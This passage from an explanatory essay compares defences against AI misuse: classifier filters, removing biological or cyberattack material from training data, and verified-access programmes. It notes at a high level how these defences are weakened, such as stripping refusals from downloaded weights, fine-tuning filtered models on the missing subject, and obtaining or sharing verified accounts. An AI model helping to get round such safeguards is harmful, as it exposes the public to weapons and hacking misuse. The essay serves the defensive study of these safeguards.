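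The drop from 79% to 54% with self-assessment was much smaller than the drop from 86% to 4.4% with the 2025 weapons classifiers. This doesn't show that narrow filters block better, because the attacks, models and designs all differed. Self-assessment also relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

Other results from the system suggest that breadth need not weaken detection. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic removed every example of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, the system still caught nearly as many cases, including 80% to 90% of the fraud. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* also treats recognising misuse as one general ability, and reports that commercial products built specifically to supervise chatbots performed poorly. Those products specialised in supervision rather than in a single subject, so their failure is only indirect evidence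 about narrow filters. If recognising harm is largely a general skill, a narrow filter's advantage would have to come from something else, such as detailed rules or a wide safety margin.

### Removing the subject from the training data

Someone who downloads a model can run it without the filter around it, and AISI notes that basic techniques can also easily remove the model's trained refusals. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the model's training text. This is practical only for a narrow subject, because removing a broad one would also remove much useful knowledge. Marshall and colleagues therefore recommend it for their narrowest tier but not for the middle one.

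In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a multi-stage filter to remove text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on what was left. The models scored much lower on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them further on text about biological threats, the subject missing from their original training. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models could withstand when developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. An attacker with enough data and computing power could presumably still teach a filtered model the subject, but that is much more work than removing a model's tendency to refuse.

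The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. They were also small, and a more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of biology. AISI describes the evidence for data filtering as early and says it is unclear how precisely the method can remove a harmful ability in practice.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar with a much larger target, removing material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. It released the model in October 2026 and the weights in November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. That was still far above its predecessor's 33%.

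Hacking may be harder to remove than knowledge of particular pathogens because it overlaps with ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair faults in software already has much of what it needs to exploit them. The two projects also differ in the size of the model, the method and the test, so comparing them can't show whether the narrower subject made the difference. The results suggest that a subject has to be separable from the rest of a model's knowledge as well as small, just as a class of pictures has to be well separated from its neighbors.

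### Limiting who can use the model

Some of the protection comes from controlling access. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field models with looser biology filters. The company can therefore keep a wide margin for the public without imposing it on these professionals, but an attacker can try to obtain a verified account. Marshall and colleagues warn that users may share their credentials and that checking someone's identity does not reveal their intentions.

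Exceptions to a filter can also be large. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an August 2026 disclosure covering eleven months of these chats. Contractors are not anonymous users, and the number of chats alone is not evidence of misuse. But a low attack success rate applies only to the traffic the filter screens.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Fable 5's restricted launch had rested on the opposite judgment, that a very broad filter could make an early release safe enough. A pause keeps the most capable models away from most attackers without narrowing what the filters must block. It also gives Anthropic time to improve the filters, though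 models that are already public remain open to attack.
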